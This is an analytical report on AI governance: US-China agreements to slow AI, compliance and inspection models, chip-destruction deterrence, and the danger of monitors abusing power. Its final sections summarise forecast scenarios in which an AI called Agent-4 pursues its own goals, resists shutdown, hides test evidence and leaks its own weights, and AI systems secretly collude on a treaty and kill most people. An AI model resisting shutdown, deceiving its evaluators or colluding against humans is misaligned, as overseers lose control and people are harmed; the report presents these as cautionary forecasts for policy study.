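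A larger lead also lowers the risk of disaster, which gives some support to people who want America to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to work on alignment. In the game, tripling the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the chance of disaster when *e* = 1. But real rivals can do more than cut corners. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not start a war to stop America from winning, and that Washington would use its lead to improve safety. They note that President Trump proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that his administration has shown little concern for alignment.

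Armstrong and his co-authors found that danger in the game rises as the teams learn more about each other's abilities, which is awkward for Plan A. Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 have abilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any abilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. If both teams know both abilities, the average lead is a third, so safety also averages a third and disaster follows two-thirds of the time. Transparency makes an agreement easier to enforce, but if the agreement breaks down, the countries will start racing close together and each will know how close the other is.

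The game also assumes that everyone wants to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because its public statements don't suggest it and neither China nor America has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. America has also repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, which suggests that it hasn't raced consistently either. If Rendall and colleagues are right, China has less reason to cheat than many American plans assume. It could still start racing if it concluded that America was.

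### When cheating pays

A simple condition shows what an agreement has to achieve. Let *G* be what a state gains from cheating if nobody catches it, *L* what it loses if somebody does, and *p* the chance of detection. On average, cheating brings (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 4 and *L* is 6, inspectors need more than a 40 per cent chance of catching the cheat. Now suppose the state expects its secret project to bring decisive dominance over its rivals, and *G* rises to 54. With the same penalty, inspectors need more than a 90 per cent chance. To bring the requirement back to 40 per cent, the penalty would have to rise to 81.

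Finding a secret project after it has produced superintelligence is no use, so *p* is the chance of finding it while the other side can still respond.

The condition is harder to meet when punishment is unreliable. The rival may catch a cheat and decide not to punish it, because punishing it would hurt the rival too. If the rival punishes only half the cheats it catches, and the others keep their gains, inspectors have to catch twice as many to deter cheating equally well. The rival may also punish an honest state by mistake, and the more a state expects this, the less it gains from honesty.

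| Situation | *G* | *L* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest advantage | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Expected dominance | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Expected dominance, heavier penalty | 54 | 81 | 40% |
| Heavier penalty, but the rival punishes only half the time | 54 | 81 | 80% |
| Heavier penalty, and an honest state has a 10% chance of wrongful punishment | 54 | 81 | 46% |

In the last row, an honest state expects to lose 8.1 from mistakes, compared with 0.6 if the penalty were 6. A government might reasonably refuse to sign an agreement with such severe penalties unless it trusted the evidence.

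Chip smuggling makes mistaken suspicion more likely. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China might want a deal but be unable to prove its good faith, because it did not know where all its own chips were. The United States would suspect that the missing chips were in a secret project. He argues that China's ability to find its chips matters more for an agreement than the United States' ability to find them. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

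### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals can also raise the penalty by threatening the project. A theory called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence, holds that any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its project. They might quietly corrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, fire missiles at its data centres. Supporters think this already describes relations between the AI powers, because such projects are fairly easy to damage. If they are right, sabotage both raises *L* and lowers *G*, because a state gains nothing from a ruined project.

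Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme. America and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. Each would be more willing to attack if the other's AI was plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

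A government would find it difficult to time an attack on a rival's AI project. Early in the project, it has little evidence of danger and might destroy an ordinary commercial data centre. By the time the evidence is good, it may have only weeks to act.

Quiet sabotage carries less risk of war, but it may not deter anyone. Engineers who don't know why a training run has failed will probably look for a fault and start again. And once governments expect sabotage, they may blame a rival for an ordinary software bug. Rendall and colleagues add that after a secret cyberattack, one side could enter a crisis unaware that its systems were already compromised, so both sides would expect to win.

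An agreement would reduce some of these dangers by defining what counts as a violation and giving officials a way to ask questions before anyone attacks. Sabotage seems more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a more orderly version of the threat, in which each side can destroy the chips the other has added since the deal. Kokotajlo says that if the deal failed with those chips intact, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

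He describes two methods. In the technical one, each country's new chips need a regular code from the other country and stop working if it doesn't arrive. In the physical one, each country builds its new data centres where the rival can reach them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side would seize the other's data centres, and the staff inside would presumably wreck the chips first to stop the rival from using them. This would avoid missile strikes on buildings near Washington. Plan A recommends both methods, partly because some politicians distrust devices that might be hacked, while others would never agree to build in Mongolia.

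Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has pointed out a weakness in the threat to destroy a cheating rival's chips. Unlike a country under nuclear attack, which has little left to lose by retaliating, a country that catches its rival breaking an AI agreement still has a working economy. It would lose much of that economy if it destroyed the rival's chips and the rival responded in kind, so the rival might cheat, betting that the threat won't be carried out.

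Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and says they should be, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. He expects them to destroy chips only to prevent something they fear even more, and to use ordinary diplomatic pressure for everything else. In the scenario's dispute over a Chinese company's continuously learning AI, for example, America might object and threaten new trade restrictions, but it probably wouldn't destroy the chips.

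This seems reasonable in 2031 but less so later, because carrying out the threat to destroy the chips would do more harm as the economy comes to depend on AI. By the time only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, destroying the chips would stop much of the production that funds the citizen's dividend. A president would have to impoverish most voters to prevent a danger that experts might still be arguing about.

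Kokotajlo accepts that the threat could fail in this way. He imagines that a new president strongly favours AI, and that American companies, after some real progress on alignment, claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments doubt the claim but aren't frightened enough to wreck the world economy, so America goes ahead. He still prefers this to the present race, because researchers would have had several more years to study the problem. But a persuasive but mistaken safety case would mislead regulators and weaken other governments' will to stop the project.

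The threat also works poorly against secret cheating. Kokotajlo's group imagined a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station. If America learned of such a project but couldn't reach it, destroying China's declared data centres would punish China but leave the hidden chips running. China would then destroy America's new chips, and the open projects would lose part of their advantage over the hidden one.

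Escalation is the other main concern. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres could encourage pre-emptive attacks, seizures and hasty destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear forces can survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas these data centres would be valuable and easy targets.

He is only partly right about pre-emption. A country that lost its chips could still withhold codes from its rival or seize the rival's data centres, so striking first would not protect the attacker from retaliation. The greater danger is that a government that expected to lose its chips soon would first use them to start an intelligence explosion. If it were only a month from superintelligence, it might think the gamble worthwhile.

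False alarms would be a particular problem for chips that need codes to keep running. A damaged cable or a software error could shut down a country's data centres and look like an attack. Engineers could let the chips run for some time without a code while officials looked for the cause, but a country that was breaking the agreement would get the same extra time. The grace period would have to be long enough to repair an ordinary fault and much shorter than the time needed to reach superintelligence. Nobody knows how long reaching superintelligence would take.

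Kokotajlo thinks several countries would welcome the data centres for the money and influence, and that the governments could find other hosts to replace Canada and Mongolia. But a host could destroy the chips on its territory, which would give it power over both the owner and the owner's rival. He expects difficult negotiations over who gets this power and says they could fail.

Davidson would avoid much of the problem by restricting new chips instead of algorithms, as Plan A* does, so that nobody would have to destroy anything. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but he prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because he thinks new types of AI are more likely to break safety methods than larger numbers of familiar ones. Extra chips could also support safer techniques that need, say, ten times as much computing power. Anyone who doubts that governments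 would carry out the threat of destruction has good reason to prefer Davidson's version.

### What inspections give away

Governments have tried to escape arms races by agreement before, but they have seldom succeeded. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may reveal too much for the inspected state's safety. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but unrestricted inspections would make that impossible. States refuse such inspections because inspectors who can see forbidden weapons can also see things that would help the inspectors' own side in a war.

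Their formal model follows one state that might arm and another that watches it. If the first state admits no inspectors, and one leaves out the small discount for future rewards, an agreement can work only when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*W* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a short period of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. *W* is how much better off the arming state would be after success than after getting caught. *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war. It is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance, because if it gave away more, it would do better to leave the agreement.

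Suppose *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.1. If *W* is 50, the agreement holds only if the chance of detection is at least a third. If *W* is 100, the chance has to be at least 89 per cent. If *W* is 120, no agreement works even with certain detection, because one attempt in ten succeeds before the other side can react and the prize is worth the risk. An AI agreement might face this problem if a secret project could reach superintelligence very quickly. Better inspection can't solve it, so the parties would have to slow such projects down, for example by keeping chips scarce or algorithms primitive.

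Admitting inspectors raises τ, but it also changes how each side would do in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman test this idea on three arms races, which together account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide. It believed that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other countries that his weapons programmes were over, which contributed to the war of 2003.
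- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count.
- During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in the rare cases where these revealed little else.

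Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because the inspections they demand are the ones the other side can't safely accept. This is plausible, though the two explanations would be hard to separate in any particular negotiation.

New technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make both inspections more informative and espionage more effective. States may also want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian benefits, a dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*. AI poses this dilemma because it has both civilian and military uses. An inspector checking a data centre for forbidden training may find commercial secrets or the plans for a weapon.

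Plan A would make most of the secrets public. If everybody can read a company's research, inspectors can't steal much of it. This removes part of the trade-off, but it gives up the advantage that secrecy was protecting, and it doesn't help with military data centres. MIRI's draft keeps more secrets, so Scher and colleagues have to accept that inspections may leak some of them.

The two countries would inspect each other, whereas Iraq could not inspect the United States, but this may not be enough to sustain the agreement. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both sides can arm and inspect each other, and one side's secrets may be worth much more than the other's.

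### Terms that both capitals could accept

Even perfect inspections would not make a state accept a bad bargain. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that rivals must first be open to a deal in principle. It also notes a tension that the strategist Thomas Schelling identified between the benefits rivals share and each side's wish for the best terms.

Friedman thinks Plan A ignores the tension between what would attract China and what Washington would accept. The plan offers China American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the front of the field. Washington would be least likely to make these concessions, but if America kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the agreement as a way of holding China back. Friedman also disputes the assumption that Chinese leaders will want a deal once they understand superintelligence. They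 might understand it well and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that came with foreign inspectors and limits on the Party.

A numerical example shows when he would be right. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 100 to either country, and losing it or suffering a disaster is worth nothing. America believes it would win 70 per cent of the races that don't end in disaster, and China believes it would win 50 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one country is overconfident. Rendall and colleagues explain that such overconfidence is likely because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may judge the balance of power differently.

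If both states think a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster, America expects 42 from racing and China expects 30. A joint programme with a 10 per cent chance of disaster is worth 90 to the two together, which is 18 more than they expect in total from racing. But if both put the danger of the race at 20 per cent, America expects 56 and China 40. Those add up to 96, so no division of the joint programme's 90 can satisfy both. In this example, agreement is possible only if both put the danger above 25 per cent.

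Friedman is therefore right that verification alone can't create acceptable terms. Fear of disaster could, but only if both governments feel it strongly enough.

Rival states might keep the agreement partly because it would give each side something to show at home. In his interview, Kokotajlo denies that China would be beating the United States, because China would gain in algorithms but America would keep its lead in computing power throughout. The agreement may still fail, because a lead small enough to reassure Beijing could be too small to satisfy Washington. Kokotajlo says, without much confidence, that America is probably less likely than China to want a deal, since it is ahead.

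His better answer is to start with American rules, as he now prefers. Many Americans already favour strict regulation of AI, whatever other countries do. He suggests that AI companies might have to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. If Washington thought the rule worth having anyway, China would not have to offer anything in return. The idea is tentative and covers only the first part of a slowdown, but it reduces the number of concessions the two governments have to trade.

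Friedman also proposes starting smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, outside help with disputes, and domestic laws that survive a change of leader. In the compliance condition, small steps keep *G* low because a state gains little by cheating on a minor rule. The approach works less well once an agreement covers the systems that could automate AI research, because the gain from cheating would jump. If AI progress is fast, the two countries might reach that point before the smaller steps had built much trust.

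### How long would it last?

Friedman reports that AI 2040 estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, this is about 6.3 per cent a year. An agreement made in 2029 would then have a 49 per cent chance of reaching 2040 in good condition, and a twenty-year halt would have a 27 per cent chance of lasting. These figures understate the chance that something useful would remain, because an agreement can be seriously impaired without breaking down completely.

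The risk is unlikely to be constant. If all of it came from the American presidential inaugurations of 2033 and 2037, the chance of failure at each would be 28 per cent. A formal treaty needs the Senate's consent, which is hard to get, but an informal deal would be easier for the next president to abandon.

The AI Futures Project has seen something like this in its war games. About ten of its roughly one hundred exercises began with America and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the rest. In roughly two of the ten, though, the governments restricted computing power without opening up the research. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment made little progress. After a couple of years a new administration removed the limits, the race resumed at great speed, and misaligned AI took over. These games are too few to show how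 often this would happen, but they illustrate how a government could keep an agreement for years and gain almost nothing from it.

The estimate also weakens the authors' objection, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, that a halt might not last a decade. If Plan A has almost an even chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired over the same period, durability alone is a weak reason to prefer it. The better argument is that a failed Plan A might leave the world in a stronger position than a failed halt would.

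If the agreement collapsed, some of its gains would survive. The alignment research would still be public, and governments would still have their records of where the chips had been and officials who knew how to inspect a data centre. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other agreements fail, because it makes whoever first deploys superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. The published algorithms would also survive, as would the new chips unless somebody destroyed them.

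The race game gives a rough way to weigh these effects. If research halves the amount by which each unit of safety slows a team down, a leader with the same lead can adopt twice as much safety without falling behind. But if openness has also halved the lead, the two effects cancel and the danger is as great as before. The outcome could then depend on enmity. Years of working together might have lowered it, in which case the leader could choose more safety even with a small lead. If the agreement had ended in accusations of cheating and the destruction of both countries' data centres, enmity would probably be higher than when they signed.

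## Can the monitors be kept from abusing their power?

A lasting agreement would bring its own danger, because its officials would know where the world's large stocks of AI chips were and what most of those chips were doing, and could shut them down. A government could use these powers against its critics. In a scenario like Plan A, it could do so just as most citizens lost the power to go on strike.

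### Three ways AGI changes government

Bullock and colleagues study governments that use AGI to do their own work, as a treaty inspectorate almost certainly would. They see two ways a society could leave Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor. A state with AGI could watch and control its citizens more closely than any state has before, which leads to the despotic Leviathan. If private groups adopt AGI faster than the state does, the state may lose the ability to govern them, which leads to the absent Leviathan. AGI could push a society either way by changing how individual officials make decisions, how agencies are organised, and how citizens tell the government what to do.

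American agencies already list more than a thousand uses of AI, most of which sort data or advise a human official. AGI could make the decisions itself, and some of those decisions would be fairer. The Internal Revenue Service has a high audit rate for poor people who claim a particular tax credit, partly because its crude software can handle only simple returns, and Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A more capable system could allow for unusual circumstances and check the complicated returns of the rich.

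The despotic risk here is perfect enforcement of the law. In 2022 the American road-safety agency recalled Tesla driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as it had learned to do from human drivers. Police can overlook this at an empty junction, and many laws are tolerable only because officials have such discretion. A government able to punish every small offence could find a charge against almost anyone. Conversely, citizens could use AI to escape oversight by hiding their money, inventing identities and generating more activity than officials could follow.

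In a "system-level" bureaucracy, a central system handles routine cases with few or no frontline staff. AGI could extend this to work that now needs judgement by running a copy of itself for each task and sharing what each copy learns. Whoever set its goals would control the whole agency, and Bullock and colleagues suggest that this centralisation may be the most important danger. Private organisations could use the same methods. If companies run by thousands of coordinated AI agents outperform slow public agencies, the state may lose its authority even if no one attacks it.

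The last channel is democratic input. Citizens might have "digital twins", AI models of themselves that respond to far more proposals than a busy person could read. This could make government more responsive, but even twins that were right 99 per cent of the time could be dangerous. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but someone who could choose the errors could switch 1 per cent of the votes from one side to the other. That would change the margin by two percentage points, enough to decide a close referendum. Outsiders could do similar damage by using AGI to manipulate opinion until people no longer trusted elections.

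Bullock and colleagues propose several remedies. Privacy technology could let an agency confirm one fact about a person without seeing everything else. Research into how AI systems reach their answers could help auditors check official decisions. Human officials would keep responsibility for sensitive judgements, and regulators would update competition law for markets that a few AI owners dominate. The public could take part through very large online consultations. One model is Community Notes on the social network X, where a correction appears under a post if users who normally disagree find it useful, and anyone can inspect the algorithm. Governments would also rehearse possible failures and test new institutions locally before they needed them.

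These measures would help a government that wanted to remain accountable, but Bullock and colleagues say less about one that didn't. They cite research suggesting that factory work made democracy more likely by making mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Automation would remove that advantage, and online consultations are a poor substitute because a government can ignore them.

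### When the state is too weak

Samuel Hammond, one of the paper's three authors, had earlier described a future in which the American state is mostly too weak. In his "default scenario", from *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), AI advances and government hardly changes. He expects slow governments either to break up or to retreat to a few core tasks. Private organisations take over the rest, including protection against the misuse of AI.

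Hammond argues that public regulation took its present form when information was hard to get and rules were hard to enforce. Cities licensed taxis, for example, partly because passengers couldn't easily judge a driver. Ride-hailing apps made drivers easy to track and rate, and in New York the taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. Hammond thinks AI will do the same to many other kinds of regulation.

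By the early 2030s in his story, regulators cannot keep track of the economy, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and people take their disputes to private AI judges. Neighbourhoods later buy their own drones and surveillance cameras, and some cities become company towns with checkpoints. After 2040, powerful computers are so common that the old AI safety rules break down, and private infrastructure companies decide who is allowed to run which systems. Around 2045, engineers in a "free city" finish training what may be a superintelligence, and no one is left to stop them from switching it on.

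Hammond assumed that the largest models would prove easy to control, but the attack on Hugging Face gives good reason to doubt this. His taxi example is also weaker than he needs, because a city can still regulate the apps, whereas a state that lost control of security might never get it back. But the basic mechanism is plausible, and a weak state can produce despotism at lower levels. Hammond himself notes that private companies don't have the same duty as governments to respect people's rights. People can leave a strict employer or housing association, but in his story few dare to travel outside the secure cities.

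If a country does nothing about AI, its state seems more likely to end up too weak than despotic. Once governments have built a system to monitor AI, the danger shifts towards despotism. The parties to a treaty could also fail in opposite ways. America might be unable to inspect its own companies while China's inspectors answered to nobody, and China could mistake America's inability for cheating. A treaty would therefore require America to strengthen its regulators and the limits on their power at the same time.

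### Who would hold which power?

Proposed AI agreements divide the power to stop a project differently. Plan A relies on national regulators who verify one another, while Scher and colleagues propose a joint body. A third proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, gives overlapping powers to an international institution and its member states. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project may itself become a world government.

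| Design | Who can stop a project | Abuse it guards against | Abuse it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Each government at home; its rival, by destroying chips | Capture of a world regulator; secret control of AI by one company or state | Governments spying on their own citizens |
| Scher and colleagues | A joint body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Either power using the body against the other | The two powers acting together against everyone else |
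| Multi-sovereign deterrence | The institution, a minority of its members or, in extreme cases, a single state | Capture of the institution | Blackmail by a minority; reckless attacks |
| Forethought | A coalition of democracies | Rule by one person or one country | Domination of outsiders; temporary rule that never ends |

Plan A has no world regulator for anyone to capture, but its governments still have to agree on what to ban. In the scenario's 2031 dispute over continuously learning AI, the American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi accepts a ban if America adopts one too. Countries generally ban a practice when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. One critic of the AI Futures Project objects that agreements should replace this kind of power bargaining with rules, and doubts that any tie-breaking procedure would satisfy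 both governments. A co-author of the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea.

The critic also worries about surveillance. Inspectors would have access to the data that passes through inference centres, and in the 2030s of Plan A nearly everything people do involves AI. The plan provides for services that keep no record of conversations, but by the critic's account only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run with this protection, about one for every 80,000 people. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with none. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines. Although each country can punish the other for breaking the chip agreement, neither has much reason to punish the other for spying on its own citizens.

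The author answered that Plan A would still work with far more private computing and without the ban on open weights. This is a substantial concession, but another commenter doubted that governments would adopt the looser version. The commenter argued that every plan that spreads power has a nearly identical alternative that leaves power with the people who carry it out, and that they will choose the alternative. Taken literally, this argument would rule out every constitution, since rulers could always prefer a version without limits. But rulers have accepted limits when other people were strong enough to insist. This is a reason to write privacy protections into the agreement at the start, while the economy still depends on voters' work.

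The joint body in MIRI's draft has a great advantage for liberty because nobody would have the most powerful AI. Officials who took over the body would gain lists of chips and researchers, but not a large workforce of obedient AI experts. The vetoes stop America and China from using the body against each other, but they don't protect a small country whose AI project both powers dislike, or a scientist whom officials keep questioning about research that the treaty never clearly defined.

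Under multi-sovereign deterrence, the institution would gather most of the computing power for advanced AI at a few remote sites and develop safe systems there. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which put key industries of recent enemies under a common executive. States that broke the rules would lose access first to the best AI, then to all advanced AI, and finally to computing power. As a check on the institution, the votes of perhaps 30 per cent of its members would be enough to switch off its computers. If that failed, a single country could attack the sites with missiles.

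Abuse is hard to get away with when a shutdown needs few votes. Suppose ten members have equal votes and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of recognising and opposing a real abuse. If three votes are enough, the members will stop it 99 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent if they need six. Now suppose each member also has a 5 per cent chance every year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason. Three or more will want one in about 1 per cent of years, and six or more almost never will. These figures favour the low threshold, but they hold only if members act independently. Three allies could threaten to shut down the world's best AI whenever they wanted a trade concession.

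The missiles are a worse safeguard, because an attack would be as hard to time as sabotaging a rival's project. The institution would probably have the world's strongest AI, so if a country waited for proof of abuse, its weapons might no longer work by then.

Forethought first asks whose instructions the first AGI should follow. If it follows the project's governing board, which is the obvious choice, the board could in effect govern the world after a large enough intelligence explosion, because the project could automate the economy, build an army and disarm every other state. How likely this is depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the explosion is. A private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its own government could take it over first.

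Forethought argues that if this is a real possibility, it becomes more desirable for several democratic governments to run the project, under temporary rules that they must renegotiate after a set number of years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. Equal shares would give people in about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much influence as an American, while shares based on population would reward whichever country created digital citizens fastest. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty. Forethought holds these views weakly and doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall.

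One reason Forethought gives for leaving out the rest of the world is that 64 per cent of respondents in a survey of 24 countries approved of military government or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all of humanity adds only about one more. This argument holds only if ratios are what matter, because the second step adds far more people than the first.

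The temporary rules are the weakest part of the design. A board that controlled a superintelligence could refuse to renegotiate, and nobody could force it to. Excluding China would also revive the race that the other three designs try to end.

### Evidence still needs a judge

All these designs rely on somebody responding properly to what the inspectors find. A gap in a chip count could be an accounting error or the first sign of a covert project, and no device can settle how a government should treat it. One critic of Plan A points out that in many of the failures it describes, the monitoring works but people respond badly to the findings. Regulators defer to companies, officials approve a safety case because they want the project to succeed, or a leader persuades himself that the time has come to push ahead. The threat of losing its chips may deter a government from deliberate cheating,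 but it has much less effect on an official who sincerely misreads the evidence in his own favour.

Bullock and colleagues mention a small case of this kind from ordinary government. A tax department used a machine-learning system to find fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies it flagged didn't exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

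The critic proposes a code of conduct that is strictest for leaders. Officials would commit themselves to telling the truth even when it hurts them, taking responsibility for the results of their actions and repairing the harm they cause, and people would judge AI systems by the same standard. This remedy is weaker than the critic's diagnosis, because a leader who can explain away an alarm can probably explain away a promise to be truthful. Lie detectors, which Plan A predicts by 2040, would catch officials who lied about the evidence but not those who had fooled themselves, and they would also be very useful to a despot.

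It seems more promising to set up safeguards so that one person's self-deception isn't enough to cause a disaster. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal channels for dissent, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a board of technical experts with binding authority. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, developers would have to show that continuing was safe, so doubt would delay the project. Governments could also decide in advance how to respond to each kind of finding, which the tax department had failed to do. Some evidence would still not fit any rule, and a board that worked closely with developers for years might come to share their ambitions.

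### Compared with an unregulated race

Supporters of these plans answer that a race would concentrate power even more. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems match human AI researchers in 2029. Competitors, some of them Chinese, begin their own intelligence explosions within months. The American government consolidates all American AI development in a single project because it fears that China will overtake it. That government would have far more control over AI than a regulator in Plan A, and the public would probably know much less about how it used that control.

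The Plan A author who answered the critic makes the same comparison about surveillance. Plans B, C and D would leave fewer companies and countries at the frontier, and the public would know less about how they trained their systems, so governments and companies could abuse AI more easily. The author accepts that Plan S might be less frightening in this respect.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks power will stay dispersed if governments leave AI alone. It is less convincing to people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion. In one of the possible futures Forethought lists, bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. A race would do little harm to liberty in that future, but a monitoring system would still give officials powers they could abuse.

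Suppose a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in lasting despotism if there is an intelligence explosion and a 5 per cent chance if there isn't, while monitors have a 15 per cent chance of becoming despots either way. Monitoring is then safer for liberty if the chance of an explosion is above 29 per cent. If better safeguards cut the risk from the monitors to 10 per cent, that threshold falls to 14 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how better safeguards would make monitoring worthwhile even for people who think an explosion fairly unlikely.

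The dangers of a race also can't justify risks that a plan could avoid. If Plan A would work with much more private computing, as its author says, those dangers are no reason to provide less.

Critics could improve the comparison by explaining in detail how power would stay dispersed without a treaty. Séb Krier, another of the corridor paper's authors, has criticised Plan A, and its authors' reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, urges the leading AI companies to write out a coherent vision of their own.

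People who are unsure about an intelligence explosion might accept monitoring powers that expire every few years unless legislatures renew them. If the danger faded, the powers would lapse without anyone having to take them away. But every renewal vote would give a new government an easy way to abandon the agreement, so each country would have to plan for what to do if its rival left.

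## How do other scenario frameworks see the transition?

The case for accepting the dangers of monitoring AI depends heavily on whether an intelligence explosion is coming and whether rival governments could agree to prevent one. Writers who disagree on these questions describe very different transitions. Some expect cooperation to come too late. Others think that a single country, better defences or the slow pace of ordinary institutions could serve the purpose of Plan A's treaty.

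### A race that diplomats fail to stop

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast, not a recommendation. They wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI systems greatly speed up AI research, and the forecast becomes much less certain. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story's 2027 changes could plausibly take as little as about ten weeks or as long as about five years. In a later note, they say that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

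The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Its AI systems multiply the speed of its research on algorithms by 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and 50 that September. When algorithms improve ten times as fast, total AI progress is only about five times as fast, because better algorithms normally provide about half of that progress and the supply of chips keeps growing at its usual rate. OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, and if the race continues, superintelligence follows in December.

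In *AI 2027*, American officials consider an arms-control treaty in August. They reason that large data centres are hard to miss and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but they would rather increase America's lead. China, which has only a tenth of the world's AI computing power, seeks a deal without success. Plan A also expects China to want an agreement because it is losing, but the two scenarios differ in how America responds.

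The two endings diverge when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, their best system, is pursuing its own goals. In the race ending, the company keeps using it. The American and Chinese AI systems later arrange a treaty that secretly serves their own interests, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls the strongest AI.

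Both endings therefore include an agreement between the great powers. But AI systems do most of the negotiating, and by then people can no longer check the terms themselves. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the forecast but calls the race ending the only realistic path in it, because the slowdown ending contains too many "wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, a company that discovered the danger this late could not prevent disaster by acting responsibly.

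### Several close competitors

A 2026 variant, which its author developed with the AI Futures Project, changes two assumptions. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down.

At first, competition makes things worse because companies release systems too early. One system removes a safety check from a hospital's medicine dispensers, which kills four patients. Later, having several companies helps because Elaris, the rival with the most reliable AI, can test Agent-4. Agent-4 hides enough evidence to make the results ambiguous, but the president still orders OpenBrain to shut it down. That decision would be much harder for a country with only one strong AI system.

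After letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, Agent-4 publishes its weights and offers help to dozens of governments, more than a dozen of which accept. By December 2027 it has access to enough weapons to bargain with. America, China and several other countries sign a treaty that shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for some months. Better verification equipment then lets the data centres reopen, and by the end of 2028 a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban. The AI systems have also secretly divided outer space among themselves, leaving a quarter of it to America and its allies.

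The treaty works in the story only because people invested in verification beforehand. The author also found it plausible that the treaty would collapse into a world war, and wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. The variant also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government more competent than *AI 2027* does, so it can't show whether several close competitors are safer than one.

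### MIRI's off switch and its alternatives

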